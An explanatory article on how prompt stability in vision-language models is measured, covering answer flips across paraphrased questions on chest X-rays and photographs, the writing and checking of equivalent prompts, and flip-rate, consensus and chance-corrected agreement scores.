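# Prompt stability in vision-language models: how it is measured and what it shows about multimodal understanding

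## What a prompt-stability test is

A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text together, has prompt stability if it gives the same answer about an image for all prompts with the same meaning. A stability test keeps the image fixed, rewords the prompt and counts how often the answer changes.

Suppose two doctors ask a VLM about the same chest X-ray. One asks "Is there a pneumothorax?" and the model answers no. The other asks "Does this X-ray show a collapsed lung?" and the model answers yes. A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, and "collapsed lung" is its everyday name, so the doctors seem to have asked the same question and got opposite answers.

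A flip is a change of answer between two equivalent prompts about the same image. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) report flips on chest X-rays. For one image, MedGemma-4B, a small medical VLM from Google, answered yes to "Does this X-ray show a pneumothorax?" but no to "Is there radiographic evidence of a collapsed lung?" Flips also occur on everyday photographs. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an openly available general-purpose VLM, answered yes to "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" but no to "Does the image show two monarch butterflies?"

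### From image and prompt to label

VLMs that label images work in one of two ways. A contrastive VLM scores how well a caption fits an image. The best-known example, CLIP, has one encoder for images and another for text. Each turns its input into a vector of length 1 in a shared space, and the dot product of the two vectors is the score. To classify an image, the user writes one caption per class from a template, for instance "A photo of a {object}" in the account that *Generative Models* (2026) gives of the method, and takes the class whose caption scores highest:

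$$\hat{k} = \arg\max_k \; v \cdot t_k$$

Here $v$ is the image vector and $t_k$ is the vector for the caption of class $k$. The template is the prompt. Rewording it moves every $t_k$ a little, which can be enough to change the predicted class.

A generative VLM writes its answer. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, in which an image encoder feeds a large language model through a small bridge module trained on large sets of image-text pairs. The language model receives the image as a sequence of tokens, the units it also uses for text, where each is a word or part of one. MedGemma-4B, for example, turns an X-ray into 256 tokens, one for each cell of a 16-by-16 grid, and places them before the user's words.

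The text of a prompt can have up to four parts: a task instruction, a question, a list of answer options and a required output format. Few prompts state all four. In *Seeing Sarcasm Through Different Eyes*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 12 VLMs judge whether posts made of a picture and a text were sarcastic. Their prompt states the task, lists analysis steps (examine the text, examine the image, look for contradictions between them) and specifies the output, a small machine-readable record with a label, a short rationale and a confidence score. Multiple-choice tests rely mainly on the question and the options. One item in *PARC*, by Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues (2025), shows two animals side by side with the question "Which animal has longer fur?" and the options "Left" and "Right". A tester can reword any of these parts. Chen and colleagues wrote three versions of each prompt,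 changing the phrasing but keeping the task, the steps and the output format the same. Other teams write and check their paraphrases differently.

The reply comes out one token at a time. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is a setting called temperature. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example with four candidate tokens that score 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At $T = 1$, their probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Greedy decoding always picks the top token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it would pick a different token about 36% of the time. That figure falls to 13% at $T = 0.5$ and rises to 55% at $T = 2$.

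The decision margin is the gap between the model's scores for its best and second-best answers. If each of the four tokens were an answer, the margin would be 2.5 − 1.35 = 1.15. For yes/no questions, Sadanandan and Behzadan subtract the score for "no" from the score for "yes", so a positive margin means yes. For example, with invented numbers, if "Is there a pneumothorax?" gives a margin of −0.4 on one X-ray and the paraphrase raises it by 0.9, the margin becomes +0.5 and the answer flips. If the original question gives −3 on another X-ray, the same increase brings the margin to −2.1 and the answer is still no. The paraphrase changed both margins by the same amount, but a count of flips includes only the first.

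Flips may not be limited to close calls, where yes and no score almost the same. When Rosenfeld and colleagues shifted the butterfly photograph sideways by a few pixels and left the question unchanged, the answer changed back and forth, and the probability moved by large amounts instead of staying near one half.

The evaluator has to turn the model's output into a label, a step called the readout. For a contrastive VLM, the label is the class of the top-scoring caption. For a generative VLM, the evaluator can let the model write a reply and then parse the text. Sadanandan and Behzadan search replies for words such as "present" or "absent" and discard the 3.2% to 8.7%, depending on the model, that they cannot classify. For example, they discard "Yes, there is no pneumothorax" because "yes" and "no pneumothorax" contradict each other.

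Instead of having the model write out a reply, the evaluator can also compare the scores it gives the permitted answers as the very next token, such as "yes" against "no", or the letter A against B, C and D. This takes little compute, but it can mislead. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) point out that a model about to write "I believe the answer is A" may put its highest probability on a token that isn't one of the options, and that a model about to write "A possible answer could be C" gives the letter A a high score. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared next-token scores with written replies on text-only models and found a mismatch on 51.4% of questions for Llama2-7b-Chat, a small model that is now several generations old. In a stability test, a reworded prompt may change only the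 form of the reply, and a careless readout will then record a changed answer where a human reader would see the same one.

### Accuracy and stability

Accuracy asks whether the answer is right. Stability asks whether it is the same answer. Schmalfuss and colleagues put the difference in symbols. For a model $M$, a prompt $p$ and the set $\mathcal{A}(p)$ of correct answers to it, accuracy on one item is

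$$acc(p) = \mathbb{1}[M(p) \in \mathcal{A}(p)]$$

and consistency, their word for stability, between a prompt and its rewording is

$$cons(p_1, p_2) = \mathbb{1}[M(p_1) = M(p_2)].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The second formula does not use the correct answer, so a tester can measure stability on unlabelled images.

A toy example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose four models each receive the same four X-rays. The first two X-rays show a pneumothorax and the last two do not, so the right answers are yes, yes, no, no.

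| Model | "Is there a pneumothorax?" | "Does this X-ray show a collapsed lung?" | Right answers, each wording | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and stable | yes, yes, no, no | yes, yes, no, no | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Stable, not accurate | yes, yes, yes, yes | yes, yes, yes, yes | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Fairly accurate, not stable | no, yes, no, no | yes, yes, no, yes | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Neither | yes, no, yes, no | no, yes, no, yes | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

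A model can be perfectly stable by always answering yes. InternVL2-8B, a 2024 model in the sarcasm study, labelled all 2,409 posts sarcastic under all three versions of the prompt. Its accuracy was 43%, the share of posts that the dataset marks as sarcastic.

There are also more recent examples of models that are fairly accurate but unstable. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked four systems, one of them text-only, multiple-choice questions about tissue slides, then reworded the questions. They detected no change in accuracy in any system, yet between 8% and 23% of the answers changed. Answers that went from right to wrong roughly cancelled those that went from wrong to right, so accuracy scores alone would not have shown the changes.

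High accuracy limits how often a model can flip. If two prompts share a single correct answer and the model answers them differently, at least one answer is wrong, so the share of flips cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates. A model that is right 75% of the time under each wording can flip on at most half the items, as the one in the table does, and a model that is right 95% of the time can flip on at most 10%. Within this limit, stability and accuracy tend to go together. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that a model's answer was far more likely to be correct on questions where it never changed, but this is a tendency across many questions. Researchers use several stability scores, some of them corrected for chance, but even a perfect score cannot stand in for accuracy, as the always-yes model shows.

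### What a flip seems to prove

Many researchers want stability tests to provide evidence about whether a model understands what it sees and reads. Chen and colleagues compare answers across prompts to learn whether the variation reflects "sensitivity to prompt phrasing rather than genuine multimodal understanding". If a model's answer depended only on the image and the meaning of the question, changing the wording while keeping both the same would not change the answer. If the answer does change, it did not depend on the image and the meaning alone.

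The image may still have had a large influence on the answer even if the conclusion is correct. In the invented example above, the X-ray and the question together contributed −0.4 and the phrasing contributed 0.9, and a model like that is using the image, though not heavily enough. The argument also depends on three premises, each of which can be false.

The prompts must be equivalent, meaning that they have the same correct answer for every image. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), a paper on training such models to be more stable, bases this equivalence on clinical intent, which is the same for "Is there evidence of pneumothorax?" and "Does this show a pneumothorax?" Both questions use the medical term, but "collapsed lung" is looser. One of the real flips that Sadanandan and Behzadan list pairs pneumothorax with "a collapsed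 lung". Another pairs "lung collapse" with atelectasis, a different condition in which lung tissue itself loses its air. A model that took the everyday phrase to cover both conditions could look at an X-ray with atelectasis and no pneumothorax, answer no when asked about pneumothorax and yes when asked about a collapsed lung, and be right both times.

The change must also be more than random noise. A model that samples its answer, with a 60% chance of yes, will contradict itself in 48% of pairs of trials (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) even if the prompt stays the same, so testers generally switch sampling off. Rosenfeld and colleagues did so by default, and Chen and colleagues used greedy decoding except where a model kept overrunning the length limit. Greedy decoding removes most of the noise, but *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports some leftover variation at temperature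 0 and traces it to floating-point arithmetic on graphics processors. Hydari and Iqbal add that companies that serve models online may batch requests differently or change the model version between calls. A tester can measure the remaining noise by sending each prompt twice and counting how often the answer flips. Only flips above that rate are evidence that wording matters.

Finally, the task must have one right answer. If two answers are defensible, rewording the prompt can change which one the model gives even though it has not misread anything. Whether an X-ray shows a pneumothorax is a question of fact, even if radiologists sometimes find it hard to settle. But there may be no right answer about whether a captioned photograph is sarcastic, and Chen and colleagues argue that the same post can reasonably be read either way.

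Even if all three premises hold, a changed answer shows that the wording mattered, but an unchanged answer does not show that the image did. This is one reason researchers interpret the same stability scores differently. They usually suspect the language prior, the answer that the question text alone makes likely because of patterns in the training data. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) examined a popular set of picture questions and found that answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87% without using the picture. Newer models can have the same problem. SlideChat, one of the pathology VLMs that Zhang and colleagues tested, answered 74.82% of questions correctly with the tissue slide and 74.41% without it.

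## How equivalent prompts are written and checked

A changed answer counts against a model only if the two prompts are equivalent. Research teams differ in which part of the prompt they reword, whether people or language models write the variants, how many variants they use, and what they accept as the same question. These choices can affect a stability score as much as the choice of model does.

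### Who writes the variants

Most stability tests keep the image fixed and reword the question. In *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*, Shah, Chen and colleagues (2019) built an early large set of rewordings written entirely by people. They started from 40,504 questions, each about a different everyday image. Annotators saw each question with its correct answer and wrote three rewordings that kept the answer the same. In a second round, annotators compared each rewording with the original and rejected it if its intent differed or its grammar was wrong. They rejected 1,320 of the 121,512 rewordings (about 1%), which annotators then rewrote.

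Later teams used language models to write the equivalent prompts. Schmalfuss and colleagues had LLaMA3-70B, an openly available text model, turn each question into an instruction ("State which animal has longer fur."), a shorter question ("Which fur is longer?") and a wordier one. They also varied the image by blurring it, brightening it or rotating it by 90 degrees. Chou, Chandhok and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write three rewordings of each question for *MM-R³*, and Sadanandan and Behzadan used GPT-4 to write rewordings for PSF-Med, their set of chest X-ray questions.

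Other tests keep the image, the question and the answer options the same and vary the instruction around them. Chen and colleagues' three sarcasm prompts are a small example. *Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025) uses 61 types of prompt for multiple-choice questions about images and videos. Most reword the instruction that follows the options, but some change the option labels, the position of the instruction or the layout of the whole prompt.

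| Source | What changes | Who writes it | Variants per question | Check for equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Question | People | 3 | People compare every variant with the original |
| Schmalfuss and colleagues | Question or image | LLaMA3-70B for questions, simple edits for images | 3 of each | Manual check of the meaning-changing questions |
| Chou and colleagues | Question | GPT-3.5, which sees the answer | 3 | People check 300 pairs, a VLM checks all |
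| Sadanandan and Behzadan | Question | GPT-4 | 3.5 on average after filtering | A language model judges every pair |
| Ismithdeen and colleagues | Instruction and layout | The researchers | 61 | No equivalence rule |

Careful writing by hand does not guarantee equivalent prompts. Sotic and Kamps (2025), in *University of Amsterdam at the CLEF 2025 Eloquent Track*, rewrote 15 questions for a text-only model in nine styles, trying to keep the content the same. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 score each rewrite from 0 to 5 for sameness of meaning. Aggressive rewrites averaged 5.0 and polite ones 4.89, but rewrites full of jargon averaged 4.28 and rewrites that encouraged slow, deliberate reasoning averaged 4.33. Based on this one model's scores, changing the tone barely affected the meaning, while technical vocabulary and a request for a different way of thinking seem to have shifted it a little.

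### PSF-Med step by step

Sadanandan and Behzadan took 9,785 chest X-rays from hospitals in Boston, Valencia and Hanoi and derived 26,850 questions from existing question sets, disease labels and radiologists' annotations. About four in five ask whether a particular finding is present. GPT-4 wrote five or six paraphrases of each question, with instructions to keep the clinical meaning and vary the phrasing. It could use synonyms, restructure the sentence, change the scope or quantity words, make the question more or less specific, or use a negation pattern.

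GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, then judged every pair against a ten-category rubric. It kept a paraphrase $q'$ of a question $q$ only if both would have the same yes/no answer for every possible chest X-ray $x$:

$$\text{answer}(q, x) = \text{answer}(q', x) \quad \text{for all } x$$

Two prompts are equivalent only if they have the same answer for every possible image, including images that aren't in the benchmark. For instance, "Is there a pneumothorax?" and "Is there a pneumothorax on the left?" have the same answer for a healthy chest and for a left-sided pneumothorax. But if a patient has air around only the right lung, the answer to the first question is yes and the answer to the second is no, so the prompts aren't equivalent.

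Paraphrases need filtering because negation can reverse the correct answer. On a clear X-ray, the correct answer to "Is there a pneumothorax?" is no, but the correct answer to "Can pneumothorax be ruled out?" is yes. An unfiltered test would record a flip for a model that answered both correctly. GPT-5-mini rejected 93.3% of the negation paraphrases, and Sadanandan and Behzadan moved them to a separate set of adversarial prompts. After all filtering, 92,856 pairs remained.

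Sadanandan and Behzadan checked the judge, GPT-5-mini, by giving 500 pairs to a model from another company, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The two models agreed on 458 pairs (91.6%). That is good agreement, but two language models can make the same mistakes. The researchers still give the loosely matched "pneumothorax" and "collapsed lung" as a typical pair of synonyms.

GPT-5-mini was also one of the models tested. Sadanandan and Behzadan ran it on the 500 questions that had caused the most flips across models, and it changed its answer on 19.3% of the paraphrases. As the judge, it had passed these paraphrases as equivalent. Either some of the pairs are not equivalent, or the model can judge two questions equivalent from their text and still answer them differently when given an X-ray. The flip rate alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

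Two annotators reviewed 100 pairs of questions to set a cut-off for a separate filter, which compares the embeddings of the two questions in a pair. An embedding is a vector that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors. The annotators judged pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.90 to be equivalent and agreed with each other 94% of the time. Below 0.85, they often found that the meaning had shifted. Because "Is X present?" and "Is X absent?" can have very similar vectors, a pattern matcher also drops any pair in which only one question contains a phrase such as "rule out" or "no evidence of".

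### Flip rates by type of paraphrase

Some kinds of rewording cause many more flips than others. Sadanandan and Behzadan break down flips by kind of rewording in their main results and again in an appendix, and the two breakdowns do not quite match.

| Type of paraphrase | Example | Flip rate, main results | Flip rate, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "cardiomegaly" to "enlarged heart" | 6–8% | 7.7% |
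| Syntax | Active to passive voice, reordered clauses | 10–15% | 8.3% |
| Framing | "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?" | 25–35% | 39.4%, under the name "negation pattern" |
| Scope or quantity | | | 10.4% |
| Specificity | | | 7.2% |

In both breakdowns, framing affects stability far more than any other type of paraphrase. The difference between synonyms and syntax is much less certain, since it nearly disappears in the appendix. According to Sadanandan and Behzadan, the gap between types of paraphrase is larger than the gap between most models, so a benchmark with only synonyms would make nearly every model look stable.

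The framing category is defined inconsistently. In the main results it covers changes such as "Can X be identified?", which contain no negation, and Sadanandan and Behzadan stress that they excluded pairs with reversed meaning. But the appendix counts 16,714 "negation pattern" paraphrases among those the judge accepted. If the judge rejected 93.3% of such paraphrases, GPT-4 must have written about 250,000 of them, yet at six per question it would have written only about 160,000 paraphrases of all kinds for the benchmark's questions. The label must therefore mean different things in the two places, and the 25–35% is best read as applying to changes of framing.

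These changes of framing also may not pass the every-possible-X-ray rule. A faint line on a rib may be a sign of a fracture without being a fracture, so a careful radiologist could answer no to "Is there a fracture?" and yes to "Is there any sign of a fracture?" Sadanandan and Behzadan hold that such changes preserve meaning, but they also say that an unclear shadow can justify different answers to "Is there a mass?" and "Could this be a nodule?" Their embedding measurements also suggest a difference in meaning, since the "negation pattern" paraphrases are farther from the original questions than any other type, at a mean distance of 0.274 compared with 0.237 for synonyms. The high flip rate therefore probably reflects both sensitivity to wording and some real differences between the questions. Radiologists could separate the two by answering both wordings on the same borderline films.

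### Same answer or same meaning

Chou and colleagues used a weaker rule. They gave GPT-3.5 a question and its answer and asked for three "rephrased questions to which the answer would be" the one given. This aims to keep the answer the same for that image, but not necessarily for others. If a photograph shows two dogs and no other animals, "How many animals are there?" satisfies the request as a rephrasing of "How many dogs are there?" because the answer to both is two. The answers would differ for a photograph of a dog and a cat.

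One of their own examples has this flaw. The original question about an infographic asks how many organisations do not plan to use social media when screening employees. One rewording asks how many do not currently use it or have no intention of using it. An organisation that does not use social media now but plans to start would be counted only under the rewording.

As long as the answers really are the same, this rule distorts scores only for models that make mistakes. A model that recognises dogs well and cats badly may get the first question right and the second wrong on some images because they are different questions, and the test would record this as sensitivity to wording.

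Chou and colleagues checked their set with human reviewers and a model. The reviewers judged 93% of 300 randomly chosen pairs equivalent. InternVL-26B, a VLM that was not among the models under test, judged 88% of all the pairs equivalent. Chou and colleagues call 88% a likely lower bound because InternVL makes mistakes, but it could also mistakenly accept pairs that are not equivalent.

An error rate of 7% sounds small, but each question has three rewordings. If each rewording has a 93% chance of being equivalent to the original, independently of the others, then the chance that all three are equivalent is

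$$0.93^3 \approx 0.80$$

and about a fifth of the questions have at least one variant that asks something else. With InternVL's 88%, it would be about a third. The independence assumption may be wrong, since some questions are probably harder to reword than others. If the bad rewordings always came in threes, only 7% of questions would contain any, and if no question had more than one, 21% would. For the rewordings that people wrote for Shah and colleagues, the same calculation gives about 3%, even before the rejected ones were replaced.

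A variant that is not equivalent to the original prompt causes a false flip only when the model answers it differently, so these figures are not estimates of false flips, but they do matter for models with low flip rates. In PSF-Med, MedGemma-4B changed its answer on 6.7% of the paraphrases for the Boston X-rays. If 7% of the pairs in a test were not equivalent, those pairs alone could in principle produce a flip rate that low.

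The number of variants matters even in a clean set, because each one is another chance for the answer to change. Sadanandan and Behzadan counted the Boston questions on which at least one paraphrase changed MedGemma-4B's answer. The share was 12.4% for questions with three paraphrases, 15.1% with four and 18.2% with five. Tests that count this way can be compared only if they use the same number of variants.

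### What goes into the set

The 61 prompt types in Promptception cover more than equivalent wordings. Some make the same request with misspellings, capital letters or stray punctuation. Others ask the model to reason step by step, promise a $100 tip, warn of penalties, add an option such as "Not sure", or say that C has been the answer to 70% of similar questions. One tells the model to act as a careless student who rushes, overlooks visual details and often makes mistakes.

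Ismithdeen and colleagues ran these prompts on ten models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and eight openly available models. Their main result is that small changes in phrasing can shift accuracy by up to 15%, but the size of the shift depends heavily on which prompts count as rewordings. On MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images, GPT-4o scored 53.5% with the plainest instruction, which asks for the letter of the correct option. When they misspelled that instruction, scrambled its word order, put it in capitals or garbled its punctuation, the score stayed between 51.8% and 53.9%. It was 64.8% with a prompt that lays out three steps of reasoning and 28.3% with the careless student prompt. The spread is about 2 points if only the altered versions of the plain instruction count as rewordings, and about 36 points if the other two prompts count as well.

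The careless-student persona changes the task. On another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, it reduced Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy by 40%, which is roughly what a user who typed the prompt would want. Most of the open models barely reacted. LLaVA-OneVision-7B, for example, went from 61.5% to 60.1% on MMStar. A score that treats every change in accuracy as a weakness would rate a model that ignored the instruction above one that followed it. Ismithdeen and colleagues sort their prompts into positive, neutral and negative groups and point out that even an ideal model could vary a lot across all three. They found that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were also more sensitive than most of the open models within each group, so the persona does not explain the whole difference.

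A seemingly harmless change in wording can also change the task. GPT-4o scored 52.7% on MMMU-Pro when told to respond only with the letter of the best choice, and 66.2% when told to put the answer, in a set format, on the last line of the response. Both instructions can look like requests for a letter, but the second leaves room to reason before answering, and it did about as well as prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning. *Promptception* counts this gap as sensitivity to phrasing, which is accurate for someone comparing published benchmark scores. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) likewise treats prompt design as part of the evaluation. But the gap is much weaker evidence about whether a model understands that two questions mean the same thing.

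### Controls

One control is to repeat the identical prompt, which measures how much answers vary without any rewording. Chou and colleagues sent each image and question to the model four times without changes. About 85% of GPT-4o's answers matched in meaning, compared with 61% when the prompts were reworded, so about 15 of the 39 points of disagreement were present without rewording. Two older models, BLIP-2 and LLaVA-1.5, ran at temperature 0 and gave matching answers every time. Ismithdeen and colleagues repeated their MMStar runs three times on the open models and found that accuracy varied by less than 0.3 points, but individual answers could still have changed. Repeats should therefore be compared answer by answer.

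Repeats do not catch a model that always answers yes, so the test also needs variants whose correct answer should change. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted the idea of pairing the two kinds of variant from software testing for text-only models, and came with a tool called CheckList. Its invariance tests make a change that should not affect the output. For example, replacing one place name with another in a tweet about an airline should not change whether a model rates the tweet positive or negative. In late 2019, Google's commercial sentiment service failed 20.8% of these cases. The paper's directional expectation tests make a change that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to the tweet should not make the rating more positive, but the Google service's rating rose in 34.6% of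 cases where negative phrases like this were added.

The airline example would still let a constant model through, since a rating that never moves never becomes more positive. The change has to be one that requires a different answer. Schmalfuss and colleagues meet this condition by negating the question ("Which animal has not longer fur?"), replacing a word with its antonym ("shorter fur") or swapping "more" for "less". They reverse the scoring for these variants:

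$$cons(p_1, p_2) = \mathbb{1}[M(p_1) \neq M(p_2)]$$

A model that always answers "Left" gets a perfect score on the rewordings and zero on the negations. Schmalfuss and colleagues also swap the two pictures while keeping the question the same, which should change the answer too. If there are more than two options, a negated question has several correct answers. They accept any of these and mark a response wrong if it includes the answer to the original question.

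The scoring method has to stay the same across all variants and handle replies in different forms. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven text-only models with 12 prompt templates and traced much of the models' apparent sensitivity to scoring by token probabilities and to rigid answer matching, which misses correct answers in unexpected words. The variation shrank substantially when a language model judged the replies instead. Ismithdeen and colleagues searched each reply for an option letter and passed unclear replies to GPT-4o mini. When they checked two models' results by hand, the extracted letter matched what a person would infer in more than 99% of cases. No scoring method can recover an answer from a reply that contains none. For example, InternVL2.5-1B, the smallest model in their test, lost 21 points on MMStar under one persona prompt because it copied the placeholder for the letter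 instead of choosing a letter.

Finally, people need to check a sample of the pairs that is large enough to support the claim. If they judge 93% of 300 pairs equivalent, the true share could plausibly lie between 90% and 96%. By the same arithmetic as before, that puts the share of questions with a bad variant between about 12% and 27%. The checkers also need to know the subject. Most people can tell whether two questions about dogs are the same, but telling a collapsed lung from atelectasis takes a radiologist. Sadanandan and Behzadan list formal human review among the improvements that would strengthen PSF-Med.

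## How agreement across prompts is measured

Running a model on a checked set of prompts produces a grid of answers, with one row per item (an image and its question) and one column per prompt. Researchers use different scores to reduce this grid to a single number, and the same grid can look nearly perfect under one score and no better than chance under another.

### Counting changed answers

Suppose a set has $N$ items, each with an original prompt and $K$ paraphrases. Write $a_{i0}$ for the model's answer to the original prompt on item $i$, and $a_{i1}$ to $a_{iK}$ for its answers to the paraphrases. Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs of prompts that get the same answer, averaged over items:

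$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{2}{K(K+1)} \sum_{0\le j<k\le K} \mathbb{1}[a_{ij}=a_{ik}]$$

The per-paraphrase flip rate compares each paraphrase only with the original:

$$F_{\text{para}} = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[a_{ij}\neq a_{i0}]$$

The any-flip rate is the share of items on which at least one paraphrase changes the answer:

$$F_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\,a_{ij}\neq a_{i0} \text{ for at least one } j\,]$$

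For example, a model might answer yes to a question about an X-ray and to three paraphrases of it, but no to a fourth. The five prompts make ten pairs, of which six agree, so pairwise agreement is 60%. One of the four paraphrases changes the answer, so the per-paraphrase flip rate is 25%. The any-flip rate for this item is 100%. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* calls these two flip rates pair-level and question-level, and gives the same values for such a case.

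Now suppose the model answers no to the original and yes to all four paraphrases. One answer out of five still differs from the rest, but the per-paraphrase flip rate rises to 100%. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), a study of text-only models, adds a mismatch rate, which compares the answer to the original with the majority answer across the paraphrases. It counts a mismatch when the answer to the original is the odd one out, but not when the answer to a single paraphrase is.

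| Score | Lone "no" on a paraphrase | Lone "no" on the original |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement | 60% | 60% |
| Per-paraphrase flip rate | 25% | 100% |
| Any-flip rate | 100% | 100% |
| Mismatch rate | 0% | 100% |

Sadanandan and Behzadan treat the original wording as special because a hospital protocol would contain one standard question. On 500 questions, they also computed a symmetric rate, the share of all pairs that disagree. It correlated at 0.94 with their usual flip rate and ranked the models in the same order. The choice of original therefore probably matters little when comparing models, though it can matter a lot for a single item.

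These scores don't change when a paraphrase shifts the decision margin but leaves the answer the same, as in the earlier example, where the margin moved from −3 to −2.1. The margin difference, $|m - m'|$, measures the size of any shift between the margin under the original prompt, $m$, and the margin under the paraphrase, $m'$. It averaged 1.63 for MedGemma-4B on 158 yes/no questions about the Boston X-rays. Computing it requires the model's internal scores, which companies that serve models online often don't provide.

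### Why one model has several flip rates

How fast the any-flip rate grows with the number of paraphrases depends on whether the same items keep flipping. If each paraphrase changes the answer with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$F_{\text{any}} = 1-(1-p)^K$$

If flips were independent, $p$ = 10% would give an any-flip rate of 27% for three paraphrases, 41% for five and 65% for ten. Real flips are not independent, because some items flip more easily than others. The any-flip rate would stay at 10% if the same items flipped under every paraphrase, and would reach its maximum of $Kp$ if no item flipped more than once.

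MedGemma-4B falls between these extremes. Sadanandan and Behzadan report that it gave different answers to 4.8% of question-paraphrase pairs on the Boston X-rays. If these flips were independent, the any-flip rates would be 13.7%, 17.9% and 21.8% for questions with three, four and five paraphrases. The measured rates were 12.4%, 15.1% and 18.2%, so the flips cluster moderately on some questions.

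This explains part of a confusing spread in the literature. The same model, on X-rays from the same Boston collection, has these published flip rates:

| Flip rate | What it counts | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7% | Paraphrases whose answer changed | Boston questions left after the language-model judge's filtering |
| 14.6% | Questions (23 of 158) | Yes/no questions, half with the answer yes |
| 18.2% | Probably questions with any flip | 2,499 questions about whether a finding is present |
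| 42.9% | Questions with any flip among five paraphrases | 98 questions, about half with the answer yes |

*PSF-Med* reports both the 6.7% and the 18.2%. It describes the 18.2% as the same flip rate restricted to questions about the presence of a finding, but that can't be quite right. After filtering, the Boston set has only 956 such questions, so the 2,499 probably come from an earlier version of the set. The 18.2% also equals the any-flip rate for questions with five paraphrases. Much of the gap between the two figures probably comes from how flips were counted, so they don't show that the model is almost three times as unstable on presence questions.

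*Consistent but Dangerous* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) reports the 42.9% rate, which is too high to result only from counting a question as flipped when any of its paraphrases changes the answer. With five paraphrases and a per-paraphrase flip rate of 6.7%, the any-flip rate would be 29% if flips were independent, and at most 33.5% (5 × 6.7%). The paper's test also uses a small set of questions balanced between yes and no and reads the answer from next-token scores, while *PSF-Med* parses written replies and discards the unclear ones. No published comparison changes one of these factors at a time.

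The choice of questions can affect the flip rate even more than the counting rule. On X-rays from Valencia, MedGemma-4B's flip rate is 13.1% per paraphrase in *PSF-Med* and 42.4% in an appendix that counts questions with at least one flip. These figures are roughly compatible, because questions from that hospital have four paraphrases on average, and a 13.1% rate per paraphrase would give 43% per question if flips were independent. *Consistent but Dangerous* reports 81.7% for 861 questions from the same collection. It calls them a "flip bank", which suggests that they were included because some model had already changed its answers to them. Such a rate is useful for comparing models on hard cases, but it does not estimate how often a doctor would see a flip.

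### Counting only correct answers

Shah and colleagues wanted a score that rewards a model only if it is right under every wording. For VQA-Rephrasings, their 2019 set of picture questions with three human rewordings each, they defined the consensus score CS(k). It takes all subsets of $k$ phrasings from a group of $n$ phrasings of one question and gives the share of subsets in which every answer is correct. If $c$ of the $n$ answers are correct, then

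$$CS(k) = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

and the score for the whole set is the average over groups. With three of four phrasings answered correctly, CS(1) is 3/4 = 0.75, CS(2) is 3/6 = 0.5, CS(3) is 1/4 = 0.25 and CS(4) is 0. CS(1) is ordinary accuracy over all the phrasings. CS(4) gives credit only if the model gets the original and all three rewordings right.

Pythia, one of the strongest models for such questions in 2019, reached 39.49% at k = 4. Another model, MUTAN, scored 56.68% at k = 1 and 32.76% at k = 4. If its errors had fallen at random across phrasings, CS(4) would have been about 10% (0.5668 to the fourth power). The measured score is about three times that, so the model tended to get a question right under all four wordings or fail on all of them. Researchers were still using the score in 2020, when Kant, Moudgil and colleagues reported in *Contrast and Classify* that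 a new training method raised it by 1.63% over an improved baseline. All of these models predate VLMs built on large language models, so their scores don't show how current models perform.

The consensus score mixes stability with accuracy. A model that gives the same wrong answer four times scores 0, as does a model that gives four different wrong answers. The score suits someone who needs right answers, but a rise in CS(4) may come from a more accurate model, a more stable one or both.

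### Correcting for chance

A model that says yes nearly all the time will agree with itself nearly all the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which social scientists use to check whether human coders label texts the same way, corrects for this. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, apply it to text-only models by treating each prompt variant as if it were a human coder. The formula is

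$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement, the share of answer pairs within an item that differ. $D_e$ is the expected disagreement, the share of pairs that would differ if the tester put all the answers for all items in one bag and drew two at random. For yes/no answers with $n_{yes}$ and $n_{no}$ in the bag and $n$ in total,

$$D_e = \frac{2\, n_{yes}\, n_{no}}{n(n-1)}$$

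Alpha is 1 if the prompts always agree, near 0 if they agree about as often as chance would produce, and negative if they agree less often than that.

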